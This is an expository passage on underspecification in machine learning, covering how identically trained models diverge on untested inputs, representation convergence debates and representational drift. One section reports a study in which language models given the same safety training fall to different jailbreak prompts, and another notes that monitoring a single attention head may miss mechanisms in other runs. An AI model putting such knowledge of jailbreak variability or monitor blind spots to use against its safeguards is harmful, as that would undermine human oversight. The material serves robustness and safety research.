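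The second case was a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. Their scores varied more on a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 test images came from that camera, against 3,712 in the standard test, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference in spread (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave risk estimates that were similarly reliable on all the familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on the new one. A clinic that bought the new type of camera could not have learned this from the standard test.

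The third case was a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. It used the records of 703,782 patients. Doctors diagnose the condition from a blood test, which hospitals routinely run, mostly in the morning. Samples taken later in the day come more often from patients who need close monitoring, so kidney injury follows 9.2% of evening samples but only 6.2% of those taken between midnight and 6 a.m. The time of a test therefore helps predict the condition, although it reflects hospital practice rather than kidney function.

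D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 recurrent networks, five with different random seeds for each of three designs. Recurrent networks read a sequence step by step and carry information forward. They then changed the recorded times in the test data and deleted blood tests that were not directly relevant. The gap between the best and worst network grew modestly, from about 1.2 points to between 1.6 and 2.0 on a 100-point score.

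Individual decisions differed more. When early-morning samples appeared as evening ones, one network withdrew 1,700 warnings. Another network, identical except for its seed, withdrew 1,663. Only 646 of these were the same warnings. (Both figures are small beside the 332,743 early-morning samples in the test data, but each one is a warning about a patient.)

A network trained without the time stamp scored 36.8, slightly above the best of the original fifteen, so a good score did not require the time stamp. But D'Amour and colleagues could still recover the time of day from that network with 85% accuracy, because other parts of the record correlate with it.

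Linear models can have this problem too. In a study of eye pressure, D'Amour and colleagues sorted genetic variants into 129 clusters of near-duplicates and built 1,000 linear models, each using one variant per cluster. The models did about equally well on British people, the group they were trained on. Their scores varied far more on people of other ancestry, and the British scores barely predicted how the models ranked there (a rank correlation of 0.135). This is the two-feature example with real data, since variants that nearly always occur together in one population can occur separately in another.

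### Shared failures and scattered ones

Underspecification makes reruns of the same training produce models that fail to different degrees or on different inputs. A drop in accuracy on new data is not enough to show it, because what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failures, such as the reliance on surgeons' ink, appear in every rerun.

Most of the drop in the ImageNet experiment was common to all the runs. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's score by an average of 56 points, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between runs. We cannot tell from reruns alone whether the training signal or the runs' common recipe caused this shared drop. But BiT lost only 31 points on the same images, so a different architecture and more pretraining could avoid much of the loss without lowering the ordinary score.

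Correcting a structural failure lowers the score on the original distribution, because the misleading feature helps there. When the failure comes from underspecification, some model that scores equally well behaves better, and developers can look for it by adding a constraint or another test.

Finding the right test can be hard, because the weak point may depend on the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network whose first layer is random and never changes. For any one trained network, they could find a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error but barely affected a network with a different random first layer.

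### Searching for different models on purpose

Work on Rashomon sets is closely related but usually concerns ordinary inputs. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally good models make conflicting predictions on inputs from the training distribution. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of inputs if they never make the same mistake. Pairs of ResNet-50 models trained by D'Amour and colleagues disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and on 51% of those in ObjectNet.

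Retraining finds such differences only by chance. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, instead train several models together and penalise them for relying on the same features. They measure reliance with the input gradient, which lists how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. For the model w1x1 + w2x2, the input gradient is (w1, w2). The penalty for a pair of models is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients. It equals 1 if the models respond to the same features in the same proportions, and 0 if their gradients are perpendicular.

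In the two-feature example, a model that uses only the cow, with weights (1, 0), and one that uses only the grass, with weights (0, 1), both fit perfectly and incur no penalty. The same is true of a pair with weights (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3). The penalty therefore makes the models different but does not ensure that either relies on something a person would recognise.

This is a serious problem for photographs, which have thousands of pixels and so a huge number of perpendicular directions. Most of these correspond to pixel patterns that never occur in real pictures. Models could differ only in their response to such patterns and still classify every real photograph identically. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty for sensitivity to unnatural changes, using unlabelled images to estimate which changes are unnatural.

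The unlabelled images must include some cows without grass or grass without cows. If x1 and x2 were equal in every unlabelled input too, the second penalty would push both weights to one half and remove the difference the method is meant to find. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend unlabelled images like those the model will be used on.

In one experiment, the method produced three models that gave the same answers to most questions about pictures but relied on different parts of the image. It also found models that did better outside the training distribution than models trained in the ordinary way. But identifying these models requires information that the training data lack, such as labelled examples from the new setting or an expert's judgement.

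*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a newer method that does something similar with a network's internal activity. It trains networks one after another and penalizes each one if a linear formula can predict its activity from that of earlier networks. Ordinary networks tended to store information in stable patterns of activity. The new networks stored it in constantly changing patterns, a type of workable solution that ordinary reruns had missed. They sometimes did better in difficult conditions outside the training distribution.

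### Accuracy often rises together

The main evidence on the other side comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They compared accuracy inside and outside the training distribution for more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to modern neural networks. In many cases the results fell almost on a line. For classifiers of small photographs, held-out accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. (Both figures use a rescaling of accuracy that stretches out differences near 0 and 100%.)

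Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Inputs from two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions. In the new data, the distance between the clouds' centres is multiplied by α, their width is multiplied by γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

Φ⁻¹(outside accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the rescaling. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 90% held-out accuracy gets about 82% outside, and one with 99% gets about 95%. The approximation improves as d grows, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to whatever a given classifier relies on. The random movement then has little effect on any of them.

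This argument assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the features on which the models differ. In the two-feature example, a move from (1, 1) to (2, 2) affects every perfect model equally, but a move to (1, 0) makes their outputs differ. D'Amour and colleagues' simplified network also shows that the direction matters, since they chose the harmful shift to match one particular model.

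Miller and colleagues found exceptions to their own result. One was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, where the outside test used images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on that outside test.

Miller and colleagues also examined D'Amour and colleagues' evidence and called it nuanced. A skin-condition classifier's results varied more between runs than chance would suggest for only one of four skin types (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues had not corrected for making four comparisons. If the tests were independent and there were no real effect, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about 11%. Miller and colleagues accepted the retinal result, however, and saw no clear contradiction between the two studies.

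### How both findings can be true

Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose the outside accuracy of a varied collection of models has a standard deviation of 15 points, and held-out accuracy explains 99% of the variance. The remaining 1% leaves a standard deviation of 1.5 points among models with identical held-out scores, which is about the size of the spreads between ImageNet reruns. A developer can use the trend to predict that a 95% model will usually beat an 80% model, but not to choose between two 95% models.

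Average accuracy also doesn't show which inputs a model gets wrong. The ResNet-50 runs had almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet, yet pairs of them disagreed on half the images. Models could still disagree like this even if there were a perfect correlation between accuracies.

The trend can even reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten pretrained networks for Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds and ten training lengths. For nearly every network, the versions with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The differences in held-out accuracy were small, and the pattern became obvious only when they added models trained to be different. But it also appeared to some extent in four of five other datasets.

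Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the reversal because of how they selected models. Many studies discard any model whose held-out score is below the best, which removes the models that could reveal a trade-off. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the longest training runs, the downward trends disappeared, and the remaining models had similar held-out scores but scattered outside scores.

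Teney and colleagues suggest that the relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data depends on the size of the shift. With a mild shift, the same features remain useful and the two accuracies rise together. With a larger shift, models that used different features differ in accuracy on the shifted data. If some features become misleading, the models that relied on them most can go from best on the original data to worst on the shifted data. Under an extreme shift, every model does badly. They describe this ordering as informal, and a developer usually cannot tell in advance which case applies.

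*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also be enough to make the correlation negative. To fit the noisy labels, the model has to use the irrelevant features, which then add errors when their values shift.

The trade-off persists in newer models that process both images and text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two of them, from the Llama and Qwen families, on pictures where familiar associations lead to wrong answers. As the share of such pictures in the training data grew, both models improved on new kinds of misleading pictures and got worse on ordinary ones. Fine-tuning may have replaced one shortcut with another.

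More data sometimes helps. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports an experiment with coloured digits in which ordinary training on 500 examples gave 69% accuracy outside the training distribution, compared with 82% for a model that could not see colour. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90% and 93%. But if two features agree in every example, as in the two-feature model, more examples of the same kind cannot separate them.

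### What makes repeated runs agree

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked what makes repeated training runs more or less alike. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering the latest signal on several channels or comparing two pulses separated by a delay. They stopped training when the networks' error fell to a low, preset level, then compared groups of 50 networks that differed only in their initial weights.

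They compared the networks' weights, after matching corresponding neurons, and their patterns of activity over time. To test behaviour outside the training distribution, they doubled the sequence length or the delay between pulses and measured how much the error varied between networks.

| Change | Activity over time | Weights | Error on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
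| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for complex weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Huang and colleagues explain the first row by proposing that fewer solutions can meet stricter demands. They mostly made tasks harder by adding channels, which could make networks' errors more alike simply because each network's error is an average over more channels. But a longer memory delay in training, which adds no channels, also made networks behave more consistently on inputs that training never included. So did scoring them on the size of the difference between two pulses as well as on which was larger.

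Comparing the weights is the least informative of the three comparisons. In these networks, reversing the sign of a neuron's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights, except its connection to itself, leaves the output unchanged. Matching up neurons does not correct for this, so some of the measured difference in weights may have no effect on behaviour.

In feature learning, a network changes its internal features during training instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Stronger feature learning made the networks' activity more alike on the training task but their errors on longer sequences more varied. Huang and colleagues suspect overfitting. Networks that work in similar ways on tested inputs can therefore still behave differently on others.

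Widening a network normally weakens feature learning, so Huang and colleagues adjusted the training to hold it constant when they tested larger networks. They warn that without that adjustment, a wider network's activity can vary more between runs. Their networks were also tiny by current standards, with at most 512 units, so their result is weak evidence about whether today's largest models are more consistent.

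*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reported that recurrent networks with identical settings can find different kinds of solution to several tasks. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained to switch between rhythms developed several different internal structures, but in most runs the neurons that produced the slowest rhythm remained relatively independent of the others. Only repeated training could show which parts of the mechanism were consistent across runs.

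## Language models trained repeatedly on the same data

Researchers can repeat a language model's fine-tuning alone or its pretraining as well. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

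All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples, and any two gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested pairs of sentences that share their words but differ in meaning. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. On pairs like this one, where the subject and object are swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, while guessing would give 50%. The runs were fairly consistent in the test's other five categories, even though held-out examples rarely test much of what those categories cover.

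According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the 100 models fall into separate basins, within which one can gradually change one model's weights into another's without raising the loss much. Models that used grammar lay in one basin and models that relied on shared words in another.

Repeating the pretraining takes far more computation. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of BERT trained with different initial weights and data order. Each version took about four and a half days to train on 16 specialised chips. Most published results about BERT had come from a few released models, so researchers couldn't tell whether a finding was true of the training recipe or only of one run.

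van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for Pythia, a family of models that predict the next word. Their collection has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size had similar accuracy on standard tests, except for two of the largest models, whose loss had spiked during training.

Individual answers from different runs agreed only moderately. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ended at about 0.5. On a question with four equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs agree 62.5% of the time. Measures of gender bias also varied a lot between runs, but the researchers attribute this to unreliable tests, so the variation may not reflect differences between the models.

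### Twins and reruns

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model pretrained again on the same data and given the same safety training would have the same weaknesses. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request despite its safety training.

Chang and colleagues started with 75 pretrained models of a billion parameters each, trained with three different seeds on each of 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a collection of text plus the choices about how to filter it, remove duplicates and mix sources. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. They then sent every model the same 3,212 adversarial prompts, collected 20 responses to each prompt, and used another model to judge which responses were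 refusals.

This gave each model a profile of 3,212 failure rates, and Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of profiles. With only 20 responses per prompt, sampling noise would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly. To correct for this, they divided the measured correlation r by √(ρaρb), where ρa and ρb are the reliabilities of the two profiles. They estimated each profile's reliability by comparing the model's odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones. For example, a measured correlation of 0.77 between two profiles, each with a reliability of 0.95, becomes 0.81.

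| What the two models share | Corrected correlation of failure rates | Chance that a prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one also does on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowered it by only another 0.032. In all 25 recipes, copies of one run matched each other better than separate runs on the same data did.

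Part of the 0.811 correlation comes from what nearly all the models have in common, since some requests are easy to refuse and some kinds of prompt work on almost every model. Chang and colleagues could subtract these general effects for 1,212 of the prompts. When they did, the advantage of sharing a pretraining run grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

The differences were large enough to identify a run. Chang and colleagues took one model's profile, looked for the most similar profile among models from all 75 pretraining runs, and found the copy from the same run every time. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still succeeded 98% of the time. Data recipes were harder to identify. Even with all the prompts, they matched only 24 of 50 models to the right recipe, though guessing would have matched about two.

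Safety training scores the models on refusing, but it is imperfect and doesn't determine which prompts still get past it. A developer who fixes one model's weaknesses therefore can't assume that the next pretraining run will have the same ones. Chang and colleagues compared 91 types of adversarial prompt and found that the type that worked best on one model was also the best on its copy in 67% of pairs, but on a new run with the same data in only 27%.

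### How often a model fails and where

The data had much more influence on how often the models failed overall. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in average failure rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of the safety training examples.

This is compatible with the correlations, because a correlation does not depend on the average level. Suppose one model fails on three prompts 10%, 20% and 60% of the time, and another fails on them 20%, 30% and 70% of the time. The correlation between their failure rates is 1, although the second model fails more often on every prompt. Changing the data can shift the average in this way with little effect on which prompts succeed most often, while a new run can change which prompts succeed and leave the average nearly the same.

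The shares are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 12 to 70% for the data and 16 to 59% for the pretraining run. Data is probably the largest influence on the average, but the pretraining run also matters. A single model typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differed from one another. Comparing two recipes using one model from each ranked them incorrectly 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. Using three pretraining runs per recipe would cut the typical error to 1.99 points.

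### Starting again from the same seed

Chang and colleagues also retrained one of the models twice from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order. The reruns' average correlation with the original was 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for runs with different seeds than to the 0.985 for copies of one run with this data recipe. This suggests that the seed did not determine the model's weaknesses.

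Graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so two runs with the same seed can have slightly different rounding errors, which may grow over a long training run. The two reruns correlated at only 0.851 even though they used the same hardware, so the different hardware and software used for the original model don't explain the mismatch.

Of two further models, one shared only its initial weights with an earlier model, and the other shared only its data order. Sharing either factor alone had no detectable effect on the correlation, which was 0.822 in both cases and 0.823 for comparable pairs that shared neither.

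In the two-feature model, a tiny rounding error causes only a tiny change in the output on (1, 0), so training twice from the same weights gives practically the same untested behaviour. But in these language models, a seed doesn't determine which adversarial prompts will work. The models are more like Lenski's bacteria, whose nearly identical populations diverged.

The same-seed result comes from a single pretrained model, but Chang and colleagues checked the main result in several ways. When two of them labelled 1,200 responses by hand, copies of one run still agreed more than separate runs did. The gap in agreement was 0.156 with the hand labels and 0.203 with the automated judge's labels for the same responses. The judge missed many refusals, and correcting for its errors lowered the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. Replacing the safety data with other public data hardly changed the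 gap in agreement.

A more important limit is that the models had at most a billion parameters and came from one family of architectures, with one method of safety training. On the main data recipe, the advantage of sharing a run was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. Three sizes are too few to show whether the advantage shrinks as models grow, and today's leading models are far larger. Testing larger models would take a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues mention a set of ten models with seven billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 hours on a single high-end chip.

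Earlier work on BERT seems to show the opposite. Chang and colleagues note that changing the pretraining seed affected BERT's answers on ordinary tasks less than changing the fine-tuning seed did. One possible reason is that fine-tuning BERT usually adds a classifier with random initial weights, whereas the safety training runs differed only in the order of their examples. The tests also differed, since Chang and colleagues used prompts designed to make models fail.

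### Biases that survive a change of fine-tuning data

Pretraining also seems to shape behaviour unrelated to safety. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement that psychologists first described in people. In the test for one of these, anchoring, a model has to choose what percentage of a budget to allocate. In one version of the question, it first has to answer whether the figure should be above 74%. If the mention of 74% raises the percentage it chooses, the model gets a positive score for anchoring.

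Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions, with three seeds for each combination. Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias scores than models fine-tuned on the same instructions, which suggests that the instructions were not the main source of the biases. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, by instructions 0.028 and at random 0.014.

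OLMo and T5 had also developed opposite tendencies on a test of belief bias, which is judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is. After Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instructions, most models kept the tendency associated with their pretraining.

A score of 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped considerably. Each model's biases also varied with the fine-tuning seed, slightly more than its scores on a knowledge test did. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and data, so the experiment can't show which part of pretraining matters. Chang and colleagues could separate the effect of the data from that of the individual run because they had several runs on the same data.

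Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned only a relatively small number of added weights, which may have been too little to change the biases. But they found the same grouping in versions of two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, that other developers had fine-tuned in full. This supports the view that pretraining influences the biases more than fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data does, though fine-tuning on narrow or ambiguous data can have much larger effects.

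### Runs that diverge and then reconverge

The Pythia runs also show when models trained on the same data become different. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five runs of each size gave to every possible next word. For two runs with probabilities p and q, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

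D = Σ p(word) × log(p(word) / q(word)),

which is zero when the probabilities are identical. If one run gives each of two words a probability of 50% and another gives them 90% and 10%, D is about 0.51. They found four phases.

| Training steps | What happens between runs |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All runs give nearly equal probability to every word, so they differ little |
| 16 to 256 | They quickly become more alike as they learn how common each word is |
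| 256 to 2,000 | They quickly diverge as they begin to use the preceding words |
| 2,000 onwards | They slowly become more alike again, at least in the larger models |

The loss fell throughout, so each run was improving even as the runs grew less alike. Suppose the right probability for some word is 0.8, and two runs start at 0.1, roughly the word's overall frequency. If one run moves to 0.6 and the other to 0.3, both are closer to 0.8 but further from each other. They converge again only if both continue to improve.

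Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had begun. After training, runs agreed closely on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they were less alike than before training, when every word had nearly the same probability. Rare words affect the loss less often, so this fits the calculation for the two-feature model, in which a rarer test allows a wider range of outputs.

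Fehlauer and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a grammar test, and the later phases also appeared in the MultiBERTs. But their largest model had only 410 million parameters, and their main sample contained 4,662 English words and parts of words.

If the trend with size continues, very large models trained on the same data might make almost the same predictions about ordinary text. But they wouldn't necessarily fail on the same adversarial prompts, because the main comparison used text from the training distribution, where the loss pushes every run towards the same probabilities. Van der Wal and colleagues didn't see a comparable recovery even in the Pythia models' answers to multiple-choice questions, where agreement between runs peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there.

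### Similar structures in different places

Some evidence from inside the models suggests that separate runs have a lot in common. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a three-million-parameter model with four seeds. Its main components were 16 attention heads, which control how information from earlier words reaches the current one. For each head and word, they estimated how changes to the head that affect the overall loss relate to changes in the prediction of that word. They then mapped the words, placing those with similar values across the 16 heads close together.

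The maps for the four seeds had the same general shape and developed in the same way. Word beginnings, numbers and repeated phrases each tended to occupy the same region across the maps. Wang and colleagues mention some differences but call the overall similarity remarkable. But in the run they studied most, 95% of the variation lay along one axis, which reflects whether the heads as a whole favour or suppress a word. Maps dominated by one axis could look alike even if individual heads have different functions in each run.

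When an attention head develops can be more consistent across seeds than where it develops. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examined the Pythia models for heads that attend to the immediately preceding word. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in every seed, but not always in the same layer.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads on a larger scale, training 26 designs of small language model, most of them 50 times each. They matched each head to the most similar one in the same layer of other runs and scored the match, with 1 being perfect. In one eight-layer model, heads in the first layer scored 1.0 and those in the fifth about 0.70. The residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to, was much more similar across runs than the heads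 were.

Adding weight decay made the heads of deeper models more alike and had almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. This is consistent with the effect of weight decay in the two-feature model.

Heads can even divide a single task differently from run to run. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ten Pythia runs with 160 million parameters. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom passed the salt to" (answer: Anna). All ten runs got 91 to 99% of these right. To find the heads responsible, He, Wu and colleagues replaced the output of chosen heads with their output on a sentence that had a different answer. If the model then switched to that answer more than 90% of the time, the chosen heads were enough to determine its answer.

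A single head was enough in two of the runs. Four runs needed two heads, three needed three, and the smallest sufficient set that He and colleagues found in the remaining run had five. A safety check that monitors one head might therefore work on one run and miss most of the mechanism in another.

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. He and colleagues built two small networks with different internal wiring that gave exactly the same outputs when compared after a set delay. The variation between heads shows that the training signal does not determine the mechanism, but further tests are needed to show whether this variation also leads to different answers on unusual inputs.

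### The claim that models share one picture of the world

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a much broader claim of convergence. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input. According to the hypothesis, as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some models learn from pictures and others from text.

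The main evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. Researchers give a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the captions. For each picture, they find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, then do the same for its caption in the language model. If three of the ten match, the overlap is 0.3. With 1,001 pictures, chance would give an average overlap of 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grew as models became more capable.

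Models that represented every input identically could still behave differently. In the two-feature example, the perfect models could all represent an input as the pair (x1, x2) and still give different outputs on (1, 0), because the output also depends on the weights each model applies to that pair. In the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, all 100 models started from the same pretrained representations but handled grammar differently after fine-tuning.

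Researchers also disagree about how much convergence there is. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. Some similarity measures give higher scores by chance when representations contain more numbers. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper pair will tend to have a higher best match even if the models are unrelated.

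Gröger and colleagues estimated these effects by randomly reassigning captions to pictures. After they corrected for the effects, the growth in measures that compare all the inputs at once largely disappeared, but the overlap between nearest neighbours remained well above chance. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) questions the evidence from neighbours too. When the number of pictures grew and the number of neighbours stayed fixed, the overlap between vision and language models dropped. The models agreed about broad categories but less about finer distinctions within them. Better language models had tended to match vision models more closely, but this trend didn't continue in recent models.

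Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace much of the dispute to differences in what researchers measured. In a larger collection, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are more similar to it, so the test requires finer agreement. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable in some comparisons. They also found that the correction for choosing the best-matching layers can remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in one of the global measures kept its direction, so they consider global convergence an open question.

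*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models share a structure of relations between inputs, though not exact distances. Part of its evidence comes from linking all the inputs in each model with the smallest total distance and comparing the links. Shi and colleagues point out that about 88% of the links that two models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the evidence from comparing nearest neighbours.

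Some measurements may underestimate the agreement. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) notes that a single caption leaves out much of a picture and adds details of its own, which lowers the measured similarity. With several captions per picture, researchers can estimate this noise and correct for it.

Models can also be similar because of their architecture rather than what they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.864 among models with random weights and 0.612 among trained models, so training made them less alike. The trained models still represented their inputs in broadly similar ways, but their reasoning differed.

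## Changes during training that the loss does not register

Separate training runs can produce different mechanisms for the same task, and a single run can replace one mechanism with another after the loss has stopped falling. Some replacements do not change the model's behaviour. In other cases, a useful behaviour disappears while the loss stays almost the same.

### Representational drift

Neuroscientists first saw the harmless kind of change in animals. When they recorded the same neurons for weeks, which neurons responded to a particular place or smell gradually changed, although the animals behaved as before. They call this representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven et al., 2025) reports that it occurs in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, humans and zebrafish. But it isn't universal. In bats that fly fixed routes, for example, the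 neurons that respond to location are exceptionally stable.

In evolutionary biology, drift means change by chance. Neuroscientists use the term for a lasting internal change during which performance stays stable, whatever its cause. If performance changes too, van der Veldt and colleagues call it learning or forgetting.

One possible cause of drift is the noise in learning itself, which moves the weights along the set of best solutions in the network that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov analysed. The rate of drift grows with the cube of the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate makes the drift eight times as fast. Each step becomes twice as large, which makes a random walk spread four times as fast. The typical squared distance of the weights from the set also doubles, which doubles the rate again because the weights move along the set only when they are off it.

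The theory also predicts that representations of familiar inputs drift more slowly. If one input makes up half of the training inputs, the formula for a large network predicts that its representation will drift at about 46% of the rate of the others. This agrees with recordings from the part of the brain that processes smells, where responses to familiar smells drift more slowly.

*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) shows that even inputs a network has learned to ignore can make its representations drift. The simplest of the paper's four networks compresses its input by keeping the directions in which the data vary most and ignoring the rest. Once it has learned to do this, each new input changes the weights in proportion to the product of its relevant part and its ignored part, so only inputs with both parts have an effect. Most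 inputs have both, so the weights keep moving and the representations of relevant inputs slowly rotate.

If every relevant direction has a variance of 1, then by Pashakhanloo's formula, raising the variance of the ignored directions from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the rotation 4.5 times as fast, and doubling their number doubles the speed. The other three networks, two of which learned by gradient descent, also drifted faster when the ignored part varied more. Irrelevant training data can therefore speed up internal change without affecting the task. It is unclear whether brains work this way. Van der Veldt and colleagues describe an experiment in which exposing mice to new environments slowed the drift for a familiar environment.

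### A code model whose neurons never settle

These theories concern small networks with very simple neurons. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, looked for drift in OpenCoder-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that writes code. He compared 35 copies saved between 4 billion and 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) into pretraining.

The study followed 169 Python constructs, such as the keyword "for". For each construct, Wilam found the 5% of neurons whose response to it most exceeded their response to the same token in another role, such as inside a comment. Two sets of prompts given to the same copy of the model picked out groups of neurons that overlapped by 84%, so he counted only changes larger than this measurement noise.

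The grammar restricts what can follow 16 of the constructs, so Wilam could also check how well the model had learned them. For example, Python requires a colon after "for x in y". The loss at such positions stopped falling within the first 4% of training. After that, it was flat in 20 of 24 series of measurements and rose slightly in the other four. Yet the group of neurons for each of the 169 constructs was still changing at the end of training.

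These neurons did affect the model's output, since removing a construct's current group raised the loss more than removing the same number of random neurons. The median difference was 0.06 at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end of training. A rise of 0.40 cuts the probability of the right token by about a third. The model came to depend more on whichever neurons were in the group at the time, although its performance had levelled off.

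Wilam also took the groups of neurons identified after 84 billion tokens of training and removed those neurons from the final model. Only 14% of them still belonged to the final model's groups, and he could not clearly distinguish the effect from that of removing random neurons.

Wilam had predicted that most groups would settle. To check that the method could have detected this, he added artificial settling to the data. The method found 99% of the abrupt cases up to 1.5 trillion tokens into training, but it missed gradual settling that began at a trillion tokens or later. After seeing the data, he also corrected the detection rule, because the original produced false positives near the end of training.

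Free wandering along a set of solutions explains only part of the result. At a constant learning rate, wandering should continue at a constant speed, but the change slowed down. Early on, about 40% of a group changed beyond the noise over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, compared with 30% near the end. The theory also predicts that neurons for common constructs change more slowly than those for rare ones, but they did not. In the one layer that Wilam measured, the weights fell increasingly short of the distance a free random walk would cover.

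About 57% of the neurons that left a group later returned, compared with 17% of similar neurons that were also outside the group at that moment. This suggests that the model uses a changing selection from a lasting pool of suitable neurons. Wilam's best-supported explanation is that many groups of neurons can do the same job and training moves among them, much as a population moves along a genotype network.

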